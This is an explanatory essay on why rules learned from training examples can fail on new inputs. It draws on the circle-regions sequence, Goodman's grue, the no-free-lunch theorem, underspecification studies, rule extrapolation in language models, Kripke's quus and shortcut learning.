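# Why a pattern learned from some examples can fail on others, and when training rewards systematic generalization

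## Patterns, examples and how a model is trained

In machine learning, generalization means applying what was learned from a set of examples to cases outside the set. A program receives examples with their correct answers, adjusts itself until its answers match, and then has to handle new inputs. It may get thousands of these right and still fail on a kind of input that looks no harder to a person. One common cause is that several rules fit every example but give different answers on other inputs, and the program has learned a rule its makers did not intend.

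The same thing can happen without a computer. Suppose we place n points on a circle and join every pair with a straight chord, choosing the points so that no three chords cross at the same spot inside. The chords divide the disc into 1 region for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, 8 for four and 16 for five. Six points give 31 regions, not the 32 that the doubling pattern suggests.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1986), in *A solution designed by A. Blokhuis*, wrote up a short proof of the true formula. Draw the chords one at a time. If a new chord crosses k earlier ones, they cut it into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, so the chord adds k + 1 regions. The total is therefore 1 (the undivided disc) plus the number of chords plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives one chord. Every set of four points gives exactly one crossing, because there are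 three ways to pair off four points on a circle and only one of them produces chords that meet inside. So the number of regions is

$$R(n) = 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4),$$

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For six points this is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

| Points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
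| True count, R(n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 31 | 57 | 99 |

R(n) equals the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle that has n entries, and the whole row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹. The two agree up to n = 5 because the row has at most five entries. At n = 6 the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the sum of the first five leaves out the last 1.

Mathematicians know many such cases. Richard Guy (1988) collected 35 patterns that appear in small examples and then fail, which he blamed on there being too few small numbers for all the uses made of them. His collection includes the circle example, with the formula (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24, which the online encyclopedia MathWorld also gives. Only one polynomial of degree four or lower passes through five given points, so a person who fitted such a curve to the five counts would have predicted 31 for the next, while a person who looked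 for a constant ratio would have predicted 32. Both would have matched all five examples. Their predictions differed because one came to the data with a preference for polynomials and the other with a preference for doubling. In a learning program, such a preference is called an inductive bias.

Doubling and R(n) are both *fitting rules*, meaning that each gives the right answer on all five examples. R(n) is also the *intended rule*, the one the problem setter wants followed on new inputs.

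### How training sets the parameters

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Each unit in the network takes in some numbers, multiplies them by parameters and passes on a result. Language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Engineers choose the layout of the network and collect examples, and an automatic procedure finds the parameter values.

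An example is a pair, an input x and its right answer y. Write f_θ(x) for the network's answer when its parameters have the values θ. A loss function ℓ turns each answer into a penalty, and a better answer gets a lower penalty. The designer has a free hand here, as lecture notes from the University of Cambridge point out; for predicting a number, a common choice is the square of the error. The training objective, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the average penalty over the N training examples:

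$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Gradient descent starts from an initial guess at the parameters and computes the direction in which a small change would lower L fastest. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats until L stops falling.

Let the five circle counts be the training set, with squared error as the loss. Doubling and R(n) both have L = 0. If the parameters reach values that compute doubling, the gradient is zero and training stops changing them. Doubling is off by 1 at n = 6, but the loss doesn't include that error because n = 6 is not in the training set. People would like to minimize the expected loss over all the inputs the model will receive, but nobody can compute that, so they minimize the average over the examples instead. *Learning Without Training* (2026) makes a similar point even for the case where new inputs come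 from the same source as the examples. The source is unknown, so the training average only approximates the expected loss.

Developers train language models in the same way, on text. The model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every possible next token. In an illustration that Jurafsky and Martin use, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Nobody has to label the right answer, because the text already contains it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next: about 0.82 if it was "all", about 2.5 if it was "that". Over a stretch of T predictions the objective is the average

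$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_\theta(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t),$$

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens. Every position in billions or trillions of tokens of text is one more example.

This stage is pretraining, and current models go through three more. In instruction tuning, the model again predicts tokens, now in instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, it gets pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training pushes it towards the chosen kind. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize a reward on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Each of these objectives scores the model only on the cases that appear in training.

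### Testing on held-out data

A model can reach a low training loss by memorizing its examples, so practitioners hold back part of the data as a test set. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. Model builders may do what they like with the training set, and their models are then ranked by their error on the test set. Like the training loss, the test error is an average over examples, but these examples played no part in setting the parameters.

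Theorists treat examples as random draws from a *training distribution*, the source of the examples together with the probability of each kind. If the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, the test error estimates the expected loss over it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, for a loss between 0 and 1 and m test examples, the probability that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 test examples, the probability of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, explains that independence is lost if anyone has used the test data in training, even just to tune the settings.

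But this guarantee applies only to the source that the held-out problems come from. Suppose a source of circle problems draws n at random from 1 to 5. Doubling has zero test error however many held-out problems we use, and that estimate is exactly right because the expected loss of doubling over that source is zero. The rule still fails at n = 6, which the source never produces. Inputs of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces are called *out-of-distribution* inputs. More held-out data from the old source doesn't show how the rule performs on them. We have to test on the new kind of input or assume something about how the learned rule continues.

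A change of source can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *WILDS* (2021), a collection of datasets for studying such changes, reports on an image classifier that developers trained on images from a mixture of world regions. It correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas but 32.8% of those from Africa, its worst region. This is a milder case than the circle because the training images came from more than one region, but a single average over the mixture would still have hidden the gap.

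Benchmark scores still give some guidance about how models will compare on data from new sources. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of Hardt's book, accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but model rankings largely do, so the better model on one dataset is usually better on the other. This helps in choosing between a strong model and a weak one. However, the pattern has been observed, not guaranteed, and it doesn't help in choosing between two models that tie on the benchmark because they have learned different rules that give the same answers on it.

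### Interpolation and extrapolation

In older terms for much the same problem, a model interpolates when a new input resembles its training examples and extrapolates when it does not. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, uses the words this way and says that a model that extrapolates is basically guessing and almost certain to fail. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as resemblance.

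The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, gives one exact way to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation. For points on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest, and for points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. An input inside the hull counts as interpolation and one outside it as extrapolation, so n = 6 is extrapolation from the cases 1 to 5.

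Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this definition breaks down for the data that neural networks handle. An image is a point with one coordinate per pixel value, so even a small image has hundreds of dimensions. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of a solid body lies close to its surface. In a ball of 100 dimensions, for example, the outermost 5% of the radius holds over 99% of the volume. A new point therefore almost always lies beyond the old ones in some direction. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that generalizing in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when the source stays the same. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem showing that, for points spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, the training set needs more than about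 2^(d/2)/d points before a new one is likely to fall inside the hull. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, 100 dimensions would require about eleven trillion points.

They also tested real images using ResNet-18, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, which turns each picture into 512 numbers. The researchers kept a random selection of these numbers and measured what share of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20, and 1% with 30. Yet networks of this sort classify new pictures well. If they are nearly always extrapolating in the hull sense, being outside the hull cannot be what makes a model fail.

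Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometry but disputed the conclusion. Every point on a bent wire lies between its two ends when measured along the wire, even if it is not on the straight line that joins them. Image data may similarly form a low-dimensional shape curled up in a high-dimensional space. To look for this shape, Bonnasse-Gahot took small image classifiers and trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in each classifier's last hidden layer to a handful and then reconstruct them. Eight numbers, in some cases four, were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in those small spaces nearly all test images lay inside the hull.

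With sixteen numbers, only about half of them did, which allowed a direct comparison. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right, and hull membership added little reliable information. So the two papers disagree about the word "interpolation" but agree that the hull is a poor guide to error. The looser idea of closeness to the training data still has support, here from small networks on two simple image collections.

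In the circle case, doubling fails at n = 6, the nearest new input, so closeness to the training examples doesn't guarantee that a pattern will hold there either. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) gives a more helpful definition. It considers all the models in a class that make the same predictions on everything the training distribution can produce, and measures how much their predictions can differ on an input a given distance outside it. The more these predictions differ, the riskier the input. Doubling and R(n) give the same values up to n = 5, then differ by 1, 7 and 29 in the next three cases.

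That leaves two questions about any trained model. Which of the rules that fit its examples did it learn? And did the training objective or the choice of examples favor the intended rule? The second question is especially important for systematic generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts, because a model can often reach a low training loss without it.

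## Why many rules fit the same examples

Doubling and R(n) are an unusual pair, because two natural formulas rarely agree on five cases and then differ. But more than one rule fits any finite set of examples that leaves some inputs out, and we can construct rival rules at will. The philosopher Nelson Goodman constructed one using a colour word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

### Grue

Choose a future date t, say 1 January 2040. An object is *grue* if someone observes it before t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Nothing has to change colour on that date. A green emerald found in 2035 is grue, and so is a blue stone that first comes to light in 2041. Goodman's argument then goes like this:

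1. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far was green.
2. All those examinations took place before t, so by the definition every one of those emeralds was also grue.
3. A generalization gains support from its observed instances.
4. So the observations support "all emeralds are grue" as well as they support "all emeralds are green".
5. For an emerald that first comes to light after t, one generalization predicts green and the other predicts blue.

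Goodman, like everyone else, expected future emeralds to be green. He asked what justifies that expectation. The record of past emeralds can't justify it alone, because that record fits both generalizations. Premise 3 must therefore be too broad. Some generalizations gain support from their instances and others don't, and we can't tell which are which from the instances alone.

Goodman answered the objection that grue is an artificial predicate by arguing that this depends on the vocabulary we start from. In our vocabulary, the definition of grue joins two colours with an "or" and mentions a date, while green needs neither. Now let *bleen* apply to blue things observed before t and to green things not observed before t. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to define green as "grue if first observed before t, and bleen otherwise", so green would seem artificial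 to them.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne later pointed to a difference between green and grue that remains when the vocabulary changes. We can see that a stone is green without knowing the date, but to tell that it is grue we must also know whether t has passed. This is a reason to prefer green, but it comes from how people tell colours apart, not from the list of examined emeralds.

### Counting the rules that fit

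When there are few possible inputs, we can list every rule that fits the examples. Let each input be three binary digits and each output 0 or 1. There are 8 possible inputs, and a rule assigns an output to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Suppose the training examples give output 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and output 1 for 100. A rule that matches these examples can assign any outputs to the other three inputs, so 2³ = 8 rules fit.

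| Rule: output 1 when the first digit is 1 and... | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the other two are both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the other two are equal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| the third is 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the input is not 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the second is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the input is not 110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| the input is not 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (no further condition) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has four 0s and four 1s, so a vote among the fitting rules would tie on every unseen input. A sixth example would eliminate half the rules, but the other four would still split evenly on each of the two remaining inputs. Most people would choose the last rule because it is the shortest to state, which is again a preference that doesn't come from the data.

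If inputs have d binary digits, the number of yes-or-no rules that fit m different examples is 2 to the power (2ᵈ − m). For d = 20, a million different examples cover over 95% of the inputs but still leave 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ fitting rules, a number with more than 14,000 digits.

### No free lunch

The even split in the table is the core of a well-known theorem. As Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) recount in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Schaffer in 1994 and Wolpert in 1996 proved that every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, 50%, over all problems with two possible answers. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple version with a short proof. Take a finite set of inputs and a finite set Y of labels, and assume that every function from inputs to labels is equally likely to be the true one.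 Then for any learning algorithm and any training set,

$$\text{expected error on unseen inputs} = \frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|},$$

where |Y| is the number of labels. To see why, pick one unseen input. The functions that match the training labels divide equally among the possible labels for that input, as they do in the columns of the table. Whatever label the algorithm chooses, it is right with probability 1/|Y|. Averaging over the unseen inputs gives the formula. A perverse algorithm that always predicts the opposite of what a sensible one would predict does equally well.

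The proof assumes that all functions are equally likely, and critics have attacked that assumption. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a sky that has been blue for the last thousand years. Under the assumption, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. If all functions are equally likely, each label is like a separate coin toss, so the assumption itself rules out learning about unseen cases from seen ones.

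There is also direct evidence that real data are not uniformly random. Almost no random string of digits has a description much shorter than itself. Among strings of 0s and 1s of a given length, at most about one in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 digits shorter. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image collections and various data tables. The image labels compressed well enough to reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that a uniformly random function produced them.

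So the theorem doesn't show that learning is hopeless in our world. But even if some rules are more probable than others, just as many fit the examples, and a learner still needs a preference that matches those probabilities. Lattimore and Hutter also mention some uneven distributions under which all algorithms still perform equally well.

Even a sensible preference among rules can fail when the training examples are unlucky. In another of their illustrations, the inputs are the sixteen strings of four binary digits, and the true label is the first digit. A learner trained on the first eight strings in numerical order sees only the label 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong on the other eight. Choosing the training strings at random would very likely have avoided this.

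### Different behaviour at the same test loss

Perhaps the trouble comes from having too few examples. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed that a language model can have unlimited data and a perfect test loss and still leave its behaviour on some prompts open. Their main example is a toy language called aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A string belongs to it if it obeys two rules:

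- R1: it has as many a's as b's.
- R2: no a comes after a b.

The prompt abaa already breaks R2, so no string in the language begins with it. The model can still satisfy R1 by adding two b's and stopping. But does a model trained only on correct strings do that?

The training objective can't settle it. Let p be the training distribution and q the model's distribution. On unlimited data, the average penalty per string equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q, a measure of the mismatch between them that is zero only when they are the same. Split each string into a prompt u of fixed length and its completion. The part of the divergence that depends on completions is

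$$\sum_u p(u)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid u)\big).$$

The loss weights each prompt by its probability. The prompt abaa has probability zero, so its completions don't affect the loss. The network still produces next-token probabilities after abaa, as it does after any sequence, but no training example shows what they should be. Statisticians call such behaviour *non-identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data from the source would not determine it.

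Reizinger and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on aⁿbⁿ strings of up to 256 letters. They then tested it on every prompt of eight letters. Only five of these 256 prompts can begin a correct string, so the other 251 are out-of-distribution. On those, the model's completions satisfied R1 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs.

They also trained two kinds of model with an extra penalty applied only to completions of out-of-distribution prompts. The adversarial models' target completions left the letters unbalanced, and the oracle models' target completions balanced them.

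| Training | Validation loss | R1 kept on out-of-distribution prompts | Range over runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34–63% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63–100% |

The models' losses are nearly equal, but their behaviour ranges from never keeping R1 to usually keeping it. This proves that models with such behaviour exist at that loss, but not that ordinary training would find the adversarial ones. In every ordinary run, the model kept R1 at least a third of the time. Because the loss did not favour keeping R1, Reizinger and colleagues attribute this result to inductive bias.

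The bias differs between kinds of network. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with several designs. A Transformer followed R1 on 65.7% of out-of-distribution prompts. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, followed it on 37.6%, and Mamba, a newer alternative to the Transformer, on 29.6%. Choosing letters at random would give 15.4%. These are the best values each model reached during training, so the Transformer's figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 43.7%. All three designs followed both rules perfectly on familiar prompts, and the Transformer had a slightly worse test loss than the other two, so choosing a design by test loss would have ruled out the one that followed R1 most often.

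### Prompts that are merely rare

In real text, hardly any prompt has a probability of exactly zero. If every possible sequence has some positive probability, a divergence of exactly zero determines the model's completions everywhere. But real training only brings the divergence close to zero, which still allows bad completions on rare prompts. If a prompt has a probability of one in a million, completions bad enough to add 5 to its penalty raise the average penalty by only 0.000005.

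Reizinger and colleagues proved a result of this kind for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. They start with a training distribution p for which earlier researchers had shown that a model matching p exactly gives the right answer after enough worked examples. They then define a distribution q that is the same as p except in the answer that follows such a list of examples. For that answer, q gives the two most likely options under p nearly equal probabilities, with the runner-up slightly ahead. A model that matches q exactly and gives its most probable answer is therefore wrong.

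The divergence between p and q is at most about log 2 ≈ 0.69 times the probability that a prompt of this form occurs. That probability shrinks at least as fast as cⁿ, where n is the number of worked examples and c is a constant below 1. If c were 0.5, the divergence for a prompt with 20 examples would be below 0.0000007. So for any positive tolerance, there is a prompt long enough that q's divergence from p is within the tolerance, yet q still fails on that prompt.

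The proof shows only that such a distribution exists. There is some indirect evidence that trained language models diverge more where data are scarce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets random elements of training such as the initial parameters. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent words than on infrequent ones. Rare words are not the same as rare prompts, but in both cases disagreement adds little to average loss.

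### Underspecification in working systems

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines the same problem in the kinds of systems that companies deploy. It calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This causes trouble when those models behave differently on other data, because the procedure provides no basis for choosing among them.

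D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference, not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day, but infections later peak at about 15% of the population with the first pair and 53% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues plotted two fits whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart. The fit depended on the value of D from which gradient descent started.

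They contrasted underspecification with a better-known kind of failure. Earlier researchers had found that a skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Ink helps predict the label in such data, so a model that ignored it would score worse on the held-out test, and we would expect every model trained on those images to have the same defect. When the problem is underspecified, a model without the defect would score just as well, and retraining with a new random seed may change which defects appear.

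D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, 50 times with different random seeds. The resulting models had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the usual ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's rank on the ordinary test gave little indication of its rank on the pixelated pictures. A larger classifier, first trained on 300 million images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated pictures, but its standard deviation there was still 0.8 points, compared with 0.1 on the ordinary test.

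The team found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times and adapted each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. All the resulting models did about equally well on the standard test, but their ratings linked professions to gender to very different degrees. The correlation between these links and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The medical results were less clear. Ten retinal-image classifiers varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training, but much of the skin-condition classifiers' variation between skin types could have been sampling noise.

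*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) uses photographs to illustrate how different rules can fit the same examples. Birds mostly appear in natural scenes and cars in cities, so a classifier can often get the label right from either the object or the background. If both work equally well on the training distribution, accuracy on held-out examples from that distribution can't show which classifier will recognize a bird in a street. Choosing the right one requires further information, such as knowing that the label refers to the object.

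A spread of accuracies doesn't show which rules the models have learned. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a task where the competing rules are known. They trained 270 small Transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. For every training string, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answer as checking that they nest properly. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. They then tested the models on strings such as `)(`, where the numbers match but the nesting fails. Most models fell into two groups, one that counted brackets and one that checked nesting. The models differed in size and training settings as well as random seed, so chance alone did not produce the split.

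A small third group judged the unfamiliar strings by their first bracket alone. These models couldn't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. They had in effect learned something like grue, with one rule for the kinds of string in the training data and another for the rest.

How much this matters depends on what people use a system for. In medicine, *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that models with comparable overall performance can differ substantially in how much retraining changes an individual patient's predicted risk. By contrast, *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training apart from some outliers. Runs can thus look alike on the usual measures, but this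 doesn't establish whether they would respond alike to further training.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested this with 278 small Transformers that differed only in seed. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but not from their coordinates. Yang and Park trained each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were outside them. The test examples mixed the two groups. They tested systematic generalization because the cities were familiar but this task had never combined them in that way.

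The models' losses before the new task were within 5% of one another, but their accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Only two of the fifteen models that reached 30% accuracy were among the 27 with the lowest initial loss. Success on the unmixed examples didn't identify the good models either, because runs that failed the mixed test fit the unmixed examples as well as runs that passed it.

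Yang and Park traced the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. They trained two poor models to imitate a good one before and during the new task. When they matched the models' internal activations, accuracy on mixed examples rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead matched the good model's next-token predictions before the new task, the poor models agreed with the good one more often, but accuracy stayed at about 7%. They repeated the activation-matching experiment in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. Its accuracy on unfamiliar questions that require two linked facts rose from 25.6% in a control condition to 40.3%.

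## What makes one way of generalizing correct

We call doubling wrong for six points on a circle because we can draw the chords and count 31 regions. The five training examples don't make it wrong, and the same holds for any fitting rule:

1. An example counts against a rule only if the rule gives a different answer on that example.
2. So the examples count against no fitting rule.
3. If two fitting rules disagree on a new input that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong there.
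4. So something other than the examples makes it wrong.

Simplicity is often good evidence that a fitting rule is correct, but it isn't what makes the rule correct, because a very simple rule can fit the examples and still be wrong, as "always 0" was in Lattimore and Hutter's illustration.

### Process, intention and convention

When people call a rule wrong even though it fits the examples, they usually appeal to one of three standards. One is the process that produced the data. In the circle problem, that process is drawing and counting, which we can do for six points as well as for five. Another is the intention of whoever set the task. The third is a shared convention, such as the grammar of a language. Someone who has heard only "walked", "jumped" and "played" might say "goed". Adding "-ed" fits every example they have heard, but "goed" is wrong because English speakers say "went".

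Researchers use several standards to judge whether a model has generalized correctly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers on correlations that a model should not use. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if it is not causal, but only 4% of the papers relied on that definition. Of the papers, 44% objected to a correlation because it fails on unseen data, 36% because it is irrelevant to the task, 28% because using it does harm, and 18% because a person wouldn't use it. Some papers gave several reasons. Bell and Wang concluded that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users want.

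For the ImageNet class "tiger", the three standards agree. ImageNet's creators meant the animal, English speakers use the word for it, and the pictures show it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to words, labelled 99.2% of the training pictures in this class "tiger".

For the ImageNet class "tiger cat", the definition, the everyday meaning of the name and the pictures don't match. ImageNet took its definitions from WordNet, a database of English words, which defines this class as a cat with a striped coat. According to Kisel and colleagues, the name more often refers in everyday English to small wild cats such as the ocelot. Many of the pictures show tigers. OpenCLIP labelled 23.8% of the pictures as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues trust this figure as an estimate of the true share.

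The tigers got in because of how the creators collected the pictures. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the creators searched the web for each class name, then showed annotators the results and asked which pictures contained that object. The annotators didn't know what the other classes were. If we repeated this procedure, we would presumably label some new photographs of tigers "tiger cat", which is wrong by both the WordNet definition and common usage.

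Models trained on such labels learn some quirks of the labelling process. Tsipras and colleagues examined 2,156 ImageNet pictures that contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of them, most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label. In pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, people often thought the military uniform was more prominent. Models still predicted the official label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random, so they matched the labelling process even where most annotators disagreed with it.

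The choice of labels affects how much progress models appear to have made on ImageNet. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels with a more careful procedure and found that the gains of recent models were substantially smaller than on the original labels. But the original labels still agree a good deal with human judgment. Tsipras and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to accept the predictions of models with higher ImageNet accuracy.

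### Quus

When the standards disagree, it is tempting to let intention decide, because we can ask the person who set the task. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a difficulty for this in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

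$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum you have ever done fits both plus and quus, a function that gives the same answers as plus until one of the numbers is larger than any you have added. Quus resembles grue, a predicate that applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. But Goodman used grue to ask which prediction past observations support, while Kripke used quus to ask what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

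The sceptic can also challenge the answer that you learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result. Your past use of "count" also fits a deviant rule that differs from ordinary counting only for large heaps. The sceptic concludes that no fact about your past use or your state of mind determines that you meant plus. If so, nothing determines what you mean now either. Kripke thought the suggestion that you meant quus was crazy and the sceptic's conclusion intolerable, but he held that if the suggestion is false, some fact must make it false.

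The most discussed candidate is a disposition. On this view, you meant plus because you were disposed to answer with the sum, even for problems nobody had given you yet. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 last year, you would have said 125, which rules out the quus defined above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the remaining problems. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, so you have no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make errors. A person who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to call that a mistake, but if her dispositions fix what she means, she means a function for which 28 is right.

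Simon Blackburn defended the dispositional view by comparing a person to a glass. The glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there, and a person could likewise be disposed to add numbers that are too large for her to add in practice. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe, and what she would do with such a brain is not one of her present dispositions.

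The problem of errors is the more serious one for machine learning. If a network's dispositions determined which rule it ought to follow, every output would be correct by definition, so the standard has to come from outside the learner. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that success on a finite set of unfamiliar cases doesn't establish that a language model has acquired the rule for further cases. For example, a model that passes a test on larger sums may be computing a version of quus with a higher cut-off.

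Kripke's own solution appeals to a community. We say that someone means plus if her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't, so intention depends partly on convention. Barman and colleagues point out that this helps less with models, because a speaker is continually open to correction, while a model under test is scored against a fixed list of past judgements. Intention can still serve as a standard despite the puzzle. People who share a language can agree on a procedure for adding numbers of any length, and that procedure gives 125, but they can't convey the intention by examples alone.

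### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. At least three rules therefore fit the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels, or go by location. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers changed the locations, accuracy dropped to chance because the network had learned the location rule.

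A *shortcut* in their sense is a rule that works on the training examples and on new examples from the same source, but fails on out-of-distribution inputs where the intended rule works. To put this in symbols, let P be the training distribution, f* the intended rule, and Q a distribution over the other inputs that matter. A rule f that fits the training examples is a shortcut if

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}[f(x)\neq y]\approx 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \Pr_{x\sim Q}[f(x)\neq f^*(x)] \text{ is large.}$$

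| Rule | Training examples | New examples from the same source | Other inputs that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | right | often wrong | unreliable |
| Shortcut | right | right | often wrong |
| Intended | right | right | right |

Noise is a property of the data, not of a rule. If someone accidentally mislabels one star as a moon, a rule that reproduces the error is overfitting, because the error won't recur in new examples. An ordinary held-out test therefore reveals overfitting, but not a shortcut. A mere mistake, such as a slip in one sum, doesn't come from a rule of this kind. One wrong answer isn't enough to distinguish a mistake from a shortcut. The star-and-moon network's errors point to a shortcut because they recurred whenever a star appeared in a moon's usual place.

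The definition compares f with the process's labels on P and with the intended rule on Q. Geirhos and colleagues also assume that the intended rule passes the ordinary test. This is true of the stars and moons but not of "tiger cat", where a classifier that kept the name for striped domestic cats would be marked wrong on every tiger with that label. The same process put these tigers in both the training and the test pictures, so they aren't random noise. Before we can say whether a model that calls some tigers "tiger cat" has learned a shortcut, we have to decide whether the labels or the WordNet definition defines the task.

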